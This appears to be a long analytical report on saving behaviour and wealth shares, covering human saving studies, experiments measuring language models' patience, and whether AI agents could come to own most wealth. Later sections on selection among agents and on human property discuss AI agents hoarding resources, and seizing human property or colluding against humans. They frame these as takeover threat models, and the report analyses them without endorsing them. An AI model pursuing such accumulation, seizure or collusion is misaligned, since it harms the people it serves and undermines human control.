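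Even a perfectly honest and skilled adviser would have to respect its client's preferences. With the excess return at 6%, a client with θ = 3 would still want only half their wealth in shares. Their portfolio would grow two percentage points a year more slowly than that of an AI agent with θ = 1 that used the same forecasts. The client would also decide how much to spend.

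## How much humans save, and why old fortunes have not taken over

The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, but how much larger depends on whether rising asset prices count as saving. It is also not entirely clear that the rich save more because they are more patient.

### What rich and poor households save

*Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) measured American households' saving by the growth in their wealth between 1983 and 1989. Among households headed by someone in their forties, the median saving rate was 1% of income in the lowest fifth of incomes, 24% in the top fifth and 51% in the top 1%. Saving rates also rose with signs of long-run income, such as education and past earnings, so the pattern does not arise only because people tend to save more in unusually good years.

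Norway taxes wealth, so its records cover the assets of the whole population. In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2025) used these records to separate capital gains, which are increases in the price of assets people already own, from other income. Excluding capital gains, the median saving rate was about 7% at almost every level of positive wealth. Including them raised the rate to about 50% for the richest 1%. Rich Norwegians saved an ordinary share of their wages and dividends, but they owned more houses and shares and did not spend the gains, which Fagereng and colleagues call "saving by holding".

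The share rule counts both kinds of saving, because gains that owners don't spend also add to their wealth. It could therefore matter a lot whether returns come as dividends or as higher share prices. Suppose automation raises the return on shares to 20%. If firms pay all of it as dividends and people save 7% of their dividends, their wealth grows by 1.4% a year. If firms pay out only 5 points and reinvest the rest, so that share prices rise by 15%, the same people grow about 15% richer each year with the same habits. But people without wages might have to sell shares to live, which Norwegians with salaries and state pensions seldom need to do.

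Earlier estimates for the United States from 1917 to 2012 put saving at about 3% of income for the bottom 90% by wealth, 15% for the next 9%, and 20% to 25% for the top 1%. These estimates were based on changes in each group's average wealth from year to year, even though some households had moved between groups. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, follows the same households over time and finds that the older method underestimates saving, most of all in the middle of the wealth distribution, and so exaggerates the differences between groups. Capital gains make up more than 80% of the saving of the richest tenth.

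The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (2025) compares Americans' wealth in 2022 with their lifetime earnings. The ratio of wealth to earnings is consistently high only in the top tenth or fifth of earners. Without accumulated capital gains, the ratio is still high in the top tenth and about the same across most of the rest.

Spending is also less concentrated than wealth. In *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models*, Hu (2026) finds this pattern in surveys from eight countries, although the difference passes the paper's strictest statistical test in only three. In an illustration based on American figures, the richest 1% own 21.5% of wealth, while the 1% who consume most account for 4.6% of consumption. The richest 1% therefore consume at most about a fifth as much per dollar of wealth as the average household.

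Such frugality may only just preserve their share. In the report's first example, wealth earned a return of 6%, and humans consumed 18% of their wealth each year and grew 2% richer. Owners without wages who consumed a fifth as much, relative to their wealth, would save more than a third of their income, yet their wealth would also grow by only about 2%. Other people's wealth grows as fast because they can save from their wages.

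### How much of this is patience

The best direct evidence on patience comes from Denmark. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, had about 3,600 middle-aged Danes choose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later, and paid them according to their choices. The researchers then matched the answers to official records of each person's wealth from 2001 to 2015. Throughout that period, the most patient third ranked on average six or seven percentiles higher in wealth among people of the same age than the least patient third. In middle age they were richer by 215,000 kroner, or about $33,000.

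Epper and colleagues found that patience predicted a person's wealth rank as well as education did, and half as well as parental wealth. About three quarters of the association remained after they controlled for income, education, inherited advantages, attitudes to risk and many other factors. The association was close to zero among the poorest, probably because impatient people with no savings cannot borrow much more.

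Choices between sums of money measure time preference imperfectly because they also reflect the interest rates that people face, but the association between patience and wealth remained after controlling for each person's interest rates. Wealth might also make people patient instead of the reverse. In a separate sample, however, answers that 2,548 Danes gave at ages 18 to 21 still predicted their wealth about thirty years later.

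A difference as small as six or seven percentiles is compatible with a theory in which the most patient eventually own everything, because one lifetime is too short for patience to create a large gap. If two owners start with equal fortunes and live off them, with θ = 2 and discount rates two percentage points apart, the more patient one is only about 35% richer after thirty years.

Patience alone also fails to explain why the rich keep so much of their wealth in old age. In a simulation by Dynan and colleagues, workers who discount the future at 2% save 12.5% of their income, while those who discount at 5% save 5.4%. The patient group should then run down its savings faster after retirement, because it has more to spend. But retirees with high incomes hardly run down their wealth. The researchers find more support for other motives, such as leaving money to heirs and preparing for medical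 bills. Carroll (2000) argues in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* that even a wish to provide for heirs cannot explain how much the richest save, and that they behave as if they value wealth for its own sake or for things it brings while unspent, such as power.

Models of the whole economy show how much inequality could come from differences in patience. *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (Stachurski and Toda, 2019) proves that wealth cannot be more concentrated at the top than income in models where people live forever, earn a safe return and have constant discount rates. In reality, wealth is more concentrated than income. An early model of this kind produced a Gini coefficient for wealth of 0.32, compared with about 0.8 in reality. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and 1 if one person has it all.

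Modest differences in patience can close that gap. In a model that Per Krusell and Anthony Smith published in 1998, letting discount rates vary from about 3% to 6% a year raises the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.25 to 0.82. A family in this model stays unusually patient for about fifty years on average, as if patient parents eventually had impatient children. If the differences in patience were permanent, the most patient family would end up with all the capital, as in Becker's model.

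A good fit does not prove that patience is the cause, because Stachurski and Toda show that risky returns can also make wealth more concentrated than income. Van Langenhove thinks the large role of capital gains supports models that emphasise differences in returns.

### Why the heirs of past savers do not own everything

If patient savers keep gaining share, some family should have owned much of the world's wealth long ago. A family that owned a millionth of it in 1500, and whose wealth grew three percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, would have owned half by about 1960. No family came close, partly because returns fell, since capital needed workers. Several other things held families back too.

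Inheritance divides fortunes. If each owner has three heirs and a generation lasts thirty years, the average heir's fortune grows 3.7 points a year more slowly than the family's combined wealth, which more than cancels a three-point advantage in growth. This explains why no single heir owns half the world, but not why the descendants don't own half of it together, because dividing a fortune leaves the total unchanged.

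An heir who spends 93% of the family fortune once every ninety years cancels a three-percentage-point advantage in annual growth, even if the two generations in between are perfectly thrifty. Trammell and Patel consider such splurges an important limit on past family fortunes. They also cite research suggesting that about half of the money people leave to heirs is money they just happened not to have spent when they died, so many estates were never part of a plan to build a dynasty.

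Even a determined saver has to hand over control at death. In Patel's interview, Trammell says that past founders of great fortunes left their money to children who squandered it or to foundations that spent it. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. At a 6% return, that leaves growth of about 1% a year, which is slower than the economy usually grows.

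Taxes, wars and confiscation can shrink all large fortunes at once. The average inflation-adjusted wealth of the richest 0.01% of American families halved between 1929 and 1980, a period that included a depression, a world war and much higher taxes on large incomes and estates. A 40% inheritance tax paid every thirty years slows the growth of a family's wealth by 1.7 percentage points a year.

Heirs who avoided all this still had to invest well. Patel argues that most of the value created over the past century came from a small part of the economy that existed at its start, and that before index funds it was very hard to own a share of everything. A family that missed the few big successes would have fallen behind. He suggests that the Rockefellers' heirs would be trillionaires today if their wealth had grown as fast as the economy. But growing with the economy only preserves a family's share.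 To raise it, the heirs would have had to earn a return above the economy's growth rate and save the difference.

New fortunes also displaced old ones. Trammell and Patel point out that founders and early employees own stakes in young firms, so the biggest new fortunes don't go entirely to the biggest investors of the past. Workers who save their wages have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

### Benjamin Franklin's two funds

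A fund can last indefinitely and has no heirs, so it avoids several of these problems. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young married craftsmen at 5% interest. Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, ending with £4,061,000.

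That was about $18 million at the exchange rate of Franklin's time. In 1990 Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's just over $2 million. If both cities paid out the planned fraction after the first century, Boston's fund grew only about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than planned, and Philadelphia's about one percentage point. Some borrowers did not repay, and fewer people qualified for loans as factories replaced apprenticeships. The managers had to find other investments, which Franklin had not anticipated.

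The planned spending reduced the final sum more than Boston's shortfall did. Without the payment after a hundred years, £1,000 at 5% would have become about £17 million, four times Franklin's final figure. Even then, the funds' share of American wealth would not have grown. Measured in dollars, the American economy also grew by about 5% a year over those two centuries, partly because the population grew more than sixtyfold.

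### What automation and longer lives would change

Full automation would weaken some of these limits for human owners, and AI agents would escape others.

| What held old fortunes back | Human owners after full automation | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Division among heirs | Continues, but more slowly if people live longer | Copies may divide a fortune, but copies with the same goals still act as one owner |
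| Spending by heirs | Continues, and heirs have no wages with which to start again | Depends on what the agent and its successors want |
| Death | Comes later, or never | Developers may replace an agent with one that has different goals |
| Spending rules for foundations | Matter little if returns are far above 5% | Apply only to foundations that agents control |
| Taxes, war and confiscation | Depend on governments | Depend on governments, and agents may have fewer legal rights |
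| Missing the best investments | Index funds and AI advisers help | Good forecasting helps |
| New fortunes from work and enterprise | Mostly disappear | New agents may displace old ones |

The legal requirement that foundations spend at least 5% of their assets each year once kept them from growing much, but it would not at a high enough return. At a return of 30%, a foundation that spends the minimum still grows by 25% a year, while the wealth of a person with a time preference of 1% and θ = 2 grows by only 14.5%. The foundation's share of their combined wealth could rise from 1% to half in 44 years.

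If people lived longer, fortunes would be passed on less often, but wealth would also stay with the old. Young people today save from their wages, and without wages they would depend on gifts until their parents died. Trammell and Patel note that if lifespans grew faster than the age at which people have children, a person might be many times richer in the last two or three decades of life than in all the earlier ones. They expect parents to respond by giving away more while still alive.

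Many of the limits in the table also constrain individual families more than humans as a group. When a new founder overtook an old dynasty, or an estate was split among several heirs, the wealth stayed in human hands. Likewise, if some AI agents displaced others, the wealth would stay with AI agents. The failure of past dynasties is therefore weak evidence that AI agents would fail to gain share from humans. To stop them, something would have to make the agents consume more, lower their returns or transfer their wealth to humans.

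### How humans could commit themselves to saving

People who worry about spendthrift heirs have long tried to restrict them. English law once allowed the fee tail, under which land passed down a family and no heir could freely sell it. Most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago. Family trusts now similarly give descendants an income but no right to spend the fortune quickly. Trammell and Patel expect more people to use such arrangements as automation approaches, and a growing share of income to go to the families and charities that do.

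Committing a fortune to a trust reduces consumption most for the first generation. If the return is 20% and the trust pays its beneficiaries 2% of its assets each year, it grows by 18% a year. Without the trust, heirs with a time preference of 2% and θ = 2 would consume 11% of the fortune each year, and their wealth would grow by only 9%. The trust therefore cuts their initial consumption by more than four fifths. But its payments double about every four years, and after 19 years they exceed what the heirs would have consumed that year without it.

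An AI agent that reinvested all its returns would still grow its wealth two percentage points a year faster than the trust. It would take 230 years to go from 1% of their combined wealth to half, compared with 42 years against the unrestricted heirs, starting from the same share.

These commitments have to survive for a long time. Heirs may persuade a court to change the terms, and legislators can abolish a whole type of arrangement, as they did with the fee tail. Trammell and Patel note that AI agents may find it much easier to commit to a policy, so an AI trustee might follow a founder's instructions more reliably than a human one. That would help humans bind their heirs, but also help AI agents bind their successors.

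A government could restrict everyone's spending instead. Public pensions already do this to some extent, because people cannot withdraw the money while they are young. Trammell and Patel suggest that without other redistribution, a legal limit on spending might be needed to stop people from using up assets that they and their descendants will always depend on.

Humans as a group could keep a large share of the world's wealth even if only a few of them were thrifty. Suppose AI agents start with 1% of that wealth and reinvest everything, and humans who own another 1% do the same at the same return. Even if all other human wealth eventually became negligible, the human share would settle at half. But that half would belong to the few humans who had reinvested from the start, or to their heirs, and they could keep it only by spending almost none of it.

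## How patient AI agents are

Hardly any AI agents have owned wealth, so nobody can yet observe how patient they are with their own money. Researchers have instead asked language models to choose between sums of money at different dates. The best recent models answer much as a careful investor would, but they are choosing on somebody else's behalf, and different instructions can make them far more or less patient.

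### Choices between money now and money later

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, compared 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model that it was choosing for a user, who could receive $100 now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They varied the larger sum, repeated each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions. They found the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices and measured the fit with a reliability score. A model scores 1 if it always takes the $100 when waiting pays less than that rate and always waits when waiting pays more.

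For 14 of the 16 models, the implied rate was between 3.8% and 7.5%. The table shows seven models, including the two exceptions.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
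| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |

Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models tended to score higher. Giving the user one of 36 names hardly changed the rates of the six models checked.

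Many of the models required the highest yearly rate for a one-month wait. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose $100 now over $105 in a month, on the grounds that the payer might default and that keeping track of the debt was not worth $5. Even an agent with no time preference can show this pattern if waiting causes a fixed amount of trouble. Trouble worth $1 adds about 12 percentage points to the yearly rate over one month, but only 0.2 points over five years.

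A rate of about 5% is also weak evidence about time preference, because choices between sums of money depend on market interest rates and on how fast the user's consumption is growing. If consumption grows by 2% a year, a rate of 5% fits a user with ρ = 3% and θ = 1 as well as it fits one with ρ = 0 and θ = 2.5.

The model doesn't own or consume the $100. In another test, Fish and colleagues told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted, from 1% to 20%, and the models' choices matched that rate 94% to 100% of the time. Models managing other people's money would probably save as much as the client asked, so their default rate would matter only when nobody gave instructions.

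### How easily the answers change

Smaller and older models often have no stable preference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question they would first choose to wait. The test was repeated after telling the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, clearly changed their answers to match the instruction. GPT-4o tended to discount later payments more when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers to one question varied widely.

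DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also became more patient when they played a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. When told to act as an AI, they tended to favour the future. But the test cannot distinguish ordinary degrees of patience, because the highest discount factor it can record is 0.95. An agent that applied this factor every four weeks would value $100 in a year at only about $51 today.

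Reasoning before answering does not guarantee consistency. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week, with waits of up to 180 days. A consistent chooser needs a larger premium to accept a longer wait. Most of the models did not fit that pattern, including several that reasoned first, and Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for longer waits. Only Qwen3-8B clearly behaved as the theory predicts, and its implied discounting changed with its reasoning turned off. Since the larger models in EconEvals were far more consistent, the inconsistency here probably reflects the weakness of small models more than a general trait of AI.

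Tak and colleagues also measured something close to satiation. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B valued gambles almost exactly by their average payoff, as an agent with θ = 0 would. When returns are high, such an owner's wealth would outgrow almost anyone else's. But the guaranteed sums in these gambles were at most $100, and even an owner who satiates quickly at great wealth should value such small amounts almost in proportion to their size. The result also depended on the prompt, because the model hardly ever gambled once the researchers told it to feel fear.

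In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a Qwen3-4B model that produce such choices. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with different time horizons, copied pieces of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checked which pieces changed the choice. The pieces with the largest effect were in the middle and upper layers.

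They also gave language models a standard psychological questionnaire, which is scored on the assumption that people value a delayed sum at its amount divided by 1 + k × the number of days. For humans, k was about 0.013, which makes $100 in a year worth about $17 now. The models' values of k were three to eight times lower, which makes the same $100 worth $39 to $63. The models were therefore more patient than the humans but far less patient than GPT-5 in EconEvals, where its choices over one year imply a value of about $95. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

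A model can also seem patient because it is confused. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 were at least 95% accurate at choosing the sum that would arrive in time. The smaller Claude models used a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

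Researchers can adjust a model's patience directly. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen3-32B that separates long-term from short-term answers. They added or subtracted this pattern while the model advised a user who could take one sum now or another later. When they subtracted it, the model recommended taking the money now over a sum 100 times larger in ten years, which implies a discount rate of at least 46% a year. When they added it, the model recommended waiting ten years for less than twice as much, which implies a rate under 6% a year. Random patterns of the same strength had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

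These changes were deliberately large, and they altered the model's advice rather than how it used its own money. But if the method also worked on agents that own wealth, anyone with access to an agent's internals could choose how patient it was.

### Agents with something to save

Choosing between two sums of money is simpler than deciding how much to save. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) examines a language model's advice on saving over a person's life and estimates which preferences best fit it. The advice seems to follow rules of thumb. About 31% of the recommended saving rates are multiples of 10%, and recommended consumption rises and falls with income. In the standard theory, people keep consumption much steadier, drawing on savings when they lose a job.

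An agent that applied such a rule to its own wealth could fall far behind at high returns. If it saved 20% of its income at a return of 30%, its wealth would grow by 6% a year, while the wealth of an agent that followed the Ramsey rule with ρ = 2% and θ = 1 would grow by 28%.

Some experiments give agents their own resources to manage over time. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) created 24 small worlds, each with six agents that ran on GPT or DeepSeek models for up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it ran out. Each day there were three cybersecurity tasks, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solved them. The agents could also talk, vote, and lend or give away energy.

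In the 12 main worlds, the agents earned 944 units of energy from 62 solved tasks and made 18,349 model calls, which would have used about 1,470 units. They lasted 11 days on average, while an agent that made no calls could have lived almost 13 days on its starting energy alone. Agents cannot talk, vote or work without making calls, so their shorter lives do not necessarily mean they used too much energy. Energy also earned no return, so even a perfectly patient agent could not have grown rich by waiting.

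The agents responded to whether they needed energy. In four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences, they made only one transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where running out ended an agent's participation.

*The Energy Society* (2026) describes a similar world, in which agents can take jobs, donate energy or stay idle. The agents are prompted to survive and maximise their energy, so a large balance would show that they followed instructions, however patient they were. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) follows 100 agents through thousands of rounds of decisions and tracks how unequal their wealth becomes and whether the same agents stay rich. This is closer to the question of wealth shares, but the total amount of money in its economy is fixed, so savings cannot multiply as machines that build more machines can.

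A direct test of patience would need agents that earn a return, keep what they save, and have something to spend it on besides survival.

### Reasons to expect patience or impatience

Several features of AI agents favour patience. Software does not age, and backup copies protect an agent from accidents that would kill a person. An agent can run on more computers as it gets richer, so it may have more use for a large fortune than a single human does. Some agents may have goals that reach centuries ahead. Training on long tasks could also teach models to give up something now for a better result later.

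But even long tasks are short compared with the decades over which fortunes grow. Training typically rewards a model for how it performs a task, and nothing that happens after the task ends affects the reward. The model might therefore end up caring only about the task, or it might have goals that extend far beyond it. Developers could not tell which from training alone, because both kinds of model could earn the same reward.

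Language models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of impatience. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down the $105, it cited the proverb about a bird in the hand. Instructions can override what a model has learned, so an agent told by its owner to spend its budget by the end of the month will probably do so.

Agents may also not last long. The dates in the version names of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are less than five months apart. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro before Fish and colleagues could finish testing it.

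### Replacement as a death rate

If an AI agent cares only about what happens while it is running, the yearly rate at which such agents are replaced is added in full to its discount rate, much as mortality is for humans. Replacement adds nothing to the discount rate if a successor with the same goals takes over the agent's wealth.

Most successors would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose an agent values what its successor achieves at a fraction s of what it could have achieved itself, and that each later replacement reduces the value by the same proportion. If replacements come at random, λ (lambda) times a year on average, the agent discounts the future at

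ρ + λ × (1 − s)

The table shows how many percentage points replacement adds to the discount rate.

| Average time between replacements | Successor's achievements count for nothing | They count for 90% | They count for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 years | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

An agent with a time preference of 1% and an average life of two years would discount the future less than a human who discounts it at 3% only if s were above 96%. When agents are replaced this often, an agent's patience depends less on its own time preference than on how similar its successors' goals are to its own. The developer usually decides how similar they are, and may replace a model because the developer wants one with different goals.

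An obsolete agent that owns shares and pays for its own server could live off its returns even if nobody would hire it. An agent that expected newer models to take its work would have a reason to save more of its wages beforehand, as people do before they retire. Obsolescence acts like a death rate only if it causes the agent to lose its money or its ability to run.

### The selection argument

Even if most AI agents were impatient, a few that saved heavily could eventually hold nearly all AI-held wealth. In the June 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel compared this to evolution, which favoured creatures with drives that helped them survive. Competition between AI agents, or between firms that use them, should likewise favour those that grow, even if no AI agent attacks people. Patel expects the winners to save more than others and to have an insatiable appetite, perhaps for computing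 power.

The winners' goals also hardly matter. Patel's extreme example is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that uses each solar system it reaches to build copies of itself. Such a probe never has to choose between consuming and investing, because building copies is both its goal and how it grows.

In a 2018 blog post, *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson argued more generally that competition would eventually favour actors who deliberately plan for the distant future. Hanson's argument does not depend on AI, whereas Patel's gives reasons why AI agents might be those actors.

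The average patience of AI agents can be a poor guide to the outcome. Suppose AI agents hold 10% of the world's wealth, and the fast savers among them hold 1% of that. The fast savers' wealth grows five percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and the other AI agents' wealth grows at the same rate as humans'.

| Years | Fast savers' share of AI-held wealth | Growth gap between AI-held and human wealth | AI agents' share of all wealth |
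|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.05 points | 10% |
| 48 | 10% | 0.5 points | 11% |
| 92 | 50% | 2.5 points | 18% |
| 136 | 90% | 4.5 points | 53% |
| 184 | 99% | 4.95 points | 92% |

A survey in the first year would show AI agents saving about as much as humans on average. Their share of wealth would rise by only one percentage point over the first 48 years, but after 184 years they would own almost all the wealth.

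This kind of selection works only if fast savers' successors also save fast. Suppose developers replace each agent every two years on average, and 2% of the fast savers' successors save at the ordinary rate. The fast savers then lose 1% of their wealth to ordinary savers each year, and their share of AI-held wealth settles at 80% instead of approaching 100%. If more than 10% of the successors save at the ordinary rate, the yearly loss exceeds the five-point advantage, and the fast savers' share shrinks towards zero. Developers could therefore prevent a takeover by fast savers without changing every agent.

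Customers and developers now decide which models get copied, and a model that hoarded its user's money would probably lose customers. Selection by wealth can start only once AI agents can keep what they earn.

Imas objected that preferences do not usually work as the argument assumes. People who build fortunes tend to eventually have enough, and many of them want admiration as much as money. The great industrialists accumulated capital and then spent it on things such as libraries. Imas added that if owners wanted no more of what capital produces, returns would fall and the rich would have less reason to invest. But Imas agreed that the argument would hold for anyone who wanted accumulation for its own sake, and did not address the point that a few such people might be enough.

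Trammell replied that the exceptions already exist. Some people, past and present, have wanted ever more wealth, but they have not taken over because their heirs and foundations spent their fortunes. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits as dividends but prefers that it build more data centres.

Trammell also described reasons other than greed to accumulate wealth without limit. People who compete for political or religious influence may each need more than their rivals, as in an arms race. A utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy beings can always use more resources, because each new being adds as much happiness as the last.

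Satiation therefore protects the human share only if it affects nearly every AI agent that can hold resources. Developers could try to ensure this by giving their agents modest goals, but a single line in a prompt can give an agent an unlimited appetite, as in The Energy Society. Such an agent would still have to keep control of its wealth for decades, and a developer or owner could stop it from accumulating more at any time by changing that line.

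## Whether human property would be respected

The growth rates above apply only to owners who keep their property. A share certificate is worth something because courts, police and company registrars act on it, and AI agents may one day do most of that work. If those agents stopped enforcing human claims, humans could lose their wealth however much they had saved.

### How insecurity affects growth

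Suppose each owner has a 1% chance every year of losing everything. After a century, 37% of them still have their property. The risk also discourages saving. In the Ramsey rule, it adds a percentage point to time preference, just as a 1% yearly risk of death does. A group that faces a yearly risk h therefore loses twice, and its wealth grows at

(r − ρ − h)/θ − h

The first h accounts for the drop in saving, and the second for the property taken. At a return of 5%, with ρ = 1% and θ = 2, a 1% risk of losing everything cuts growth from 2% to 0.5%. This assumes that having saved makes no difference to people after they lose everything, because they then live on aid or die.

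Owners can also lose property a little at a time. A government might levy 1% of all wealth each year or let inflation erode the value of bonds. A company's managers might issue cheap new shares to insiders, which dilutes everyone else's stake. Courts might stop enforcing some contracts. A steady loss works like a lower return. The table compares three kinds of insecurity that each take 1% of wealth a year on average, with the same return and preferences as before.

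| What owners face | Yearly consumption, as a share of wealth | Growth of the group's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | 3% | 2% |
| A certain loss of 1% a year | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| A 2% yearly chance of losing half | 2% | 2% |
| A 1% yearly chance of losing everything | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Owners who expect to lose only part of their wealth still have a reason to save, and with θ = 2 they consume less to make up for the loss. Those who might lose half save so much that the group's wealth grows as fast as it would without the risk. These owners would consume more only if they might lose everything.

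If θ is 2 for both groups but only humans face a 1% risk each year of losing everything, the growth gap widens by 1.5 percentage points, as much as if humans' time preference had risen by three percentage points. If AI agents receive what humans lose, the gap widens further, by one percentage point when the two groups are equally rich.

At present, AI agents' property is less secure than humans', because a developer can legally take whatever its agent holds. Suppose AI agents discount the future at 1% a year and humans at 3%, with θ = 2 for both. The agents' wealth would normally grow one percentage point a year faster than humans'. If only the agents faced a 1% yearly risk of losing everything, their wealth would grow half a point more slowly than humans'.

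These averages describe many owners with separate risks. If all humans might instead lose everything at once, there is a 37% chance that they have lost nothing after a century, and otherwise they have lost everything. Under a constant risk, however small, everyone eventually loses their property. Human claims can last indefinitely only if the risk keeps shrinking. For example, if it starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth each year, the claims have an 82% chance of surviving forever.

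### Why AI agents might protect human property

Assadi argues that AI agents with property of their own would have a reason to protect everybody's. Assadi's example is Alaska, where the property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. In Assadi's view, they refrain mainly because taking it would make everyone else fear being next, and people who fear losing their property stop working and investing.

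On this account, property is a focal point, a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it. It doesn't require owners to like each other or share values. Assadi notes that many hunter-gatherers have little private property and punish skilled hunters who refuse to share, so respect for property probably doesn't depend on a human instinct that AI agents would lack.

There is some evidence that owning assets gives people a stake in peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. An AI agent might respond differently from these human voters.

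On AXRP, Filan objected that property rights are useful because they encourage owners to do useful things, which humans in an automated economy might no longer do. AI agents could agree to take property only from those who do no work, so agents that worked would have nothing to fear. By contrast, if Alaskans had their property taken, other Americans could easily imagine the same happening to them.

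Assadi replied that AI agents will become obsolete too. Today's best agents may have nothing to sell once better ones arrive, but they will still own what they saved. If they had helped to set a precedent for taking property from idle owners, their own savings could be taken next.

This reply works best for patient agents. An agent that expects to become obsolete in twenty years and discounts the future at 1% a year gives that danger 82% of the weight of an immediate one. At a discount rate of 50% a year, the agent gives it almost no weight. An agent that cared only about its current task wouldn't mind what happened to its savings afterwards.

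Filan asked about agents that never become obsolete, perhaps because they can always be upgraded. Suppose they do 60% of the work and lesser agents do the rest. Assadi suggested that an attack on humans would alarm the lesser agents, who might strike or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the top agents could seize the lesser agents' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi answered that the lesser agents could wreck the computers first, which is easier than ruining land. Filan thought owners might guard valuable computers much better, and both considered the question open.

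### If AI agents cooperate better than humans

AI agents could also settle on a different rule. Assadi considers three, which would allow property only for a single superintelligence, only for agents far better than humans at coordinating, or only for AIs.

If AI agents could reliably promise to respect each other's property, they could take everything from humans without fearing that other agents would then take what they own. Assadi doubts that coordination problems will disappear so completely. Even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have private information or cannot commit themselves. Neural networks are too opaque for an agent to prove its intentions by showing its code. Several agents could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

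Assadi adds that large differences in sophistication do not normally lead to theft between parties that share a legal system. Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, even though he could never understand how Amazon works. But a government stronger than either of them protects the ice cream seller, so the example is reassuring only if that government would still protect humans.

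Filan, AXRP's host, compared humans with animals instead. Language lets humans cooperate in ways that animals cannot, and he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if no further advance of that size were possible. He added that humans kill pigs, although a pig presumably doesn't want to die. Assadi replied that people cannot explain a trade to an animal, that animals do not respect each other's lives either, and that most people have never thought about setting an example for AI. Filan answered that most people who work on AI risk do think about AI and still eat meat, which suggests that the fear of AI treating humans the same way has little effect on them.

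Filan also worried that once one AI stole human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. Even if each AI had only a 0.5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one of a hundred AIs acting independently would try is 39%. Assadi agreed this was concerning, but thought AIs might police each other to protect the system.

On a rule that only AIs may own property, Assadi argues that most divisions between groups never lead to war. Denying AIs all rights would make the division between humans and AIs more important, and slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AIs would probably agree at some point to take human property while respecting each other's. He says this has often happened to groups that were rich but had lost their power.

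Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI can do everything alone, because such an AI needs nobody's trust. This could happen if AI systems improved their own software so quickly that one of them far outpaced the rest of the world. In early 2026, Assadi put the chance of such rapid improvement at 5% to 10%, partly because past progress had depended on more chips and data, which would not grow fast enough to keep up.

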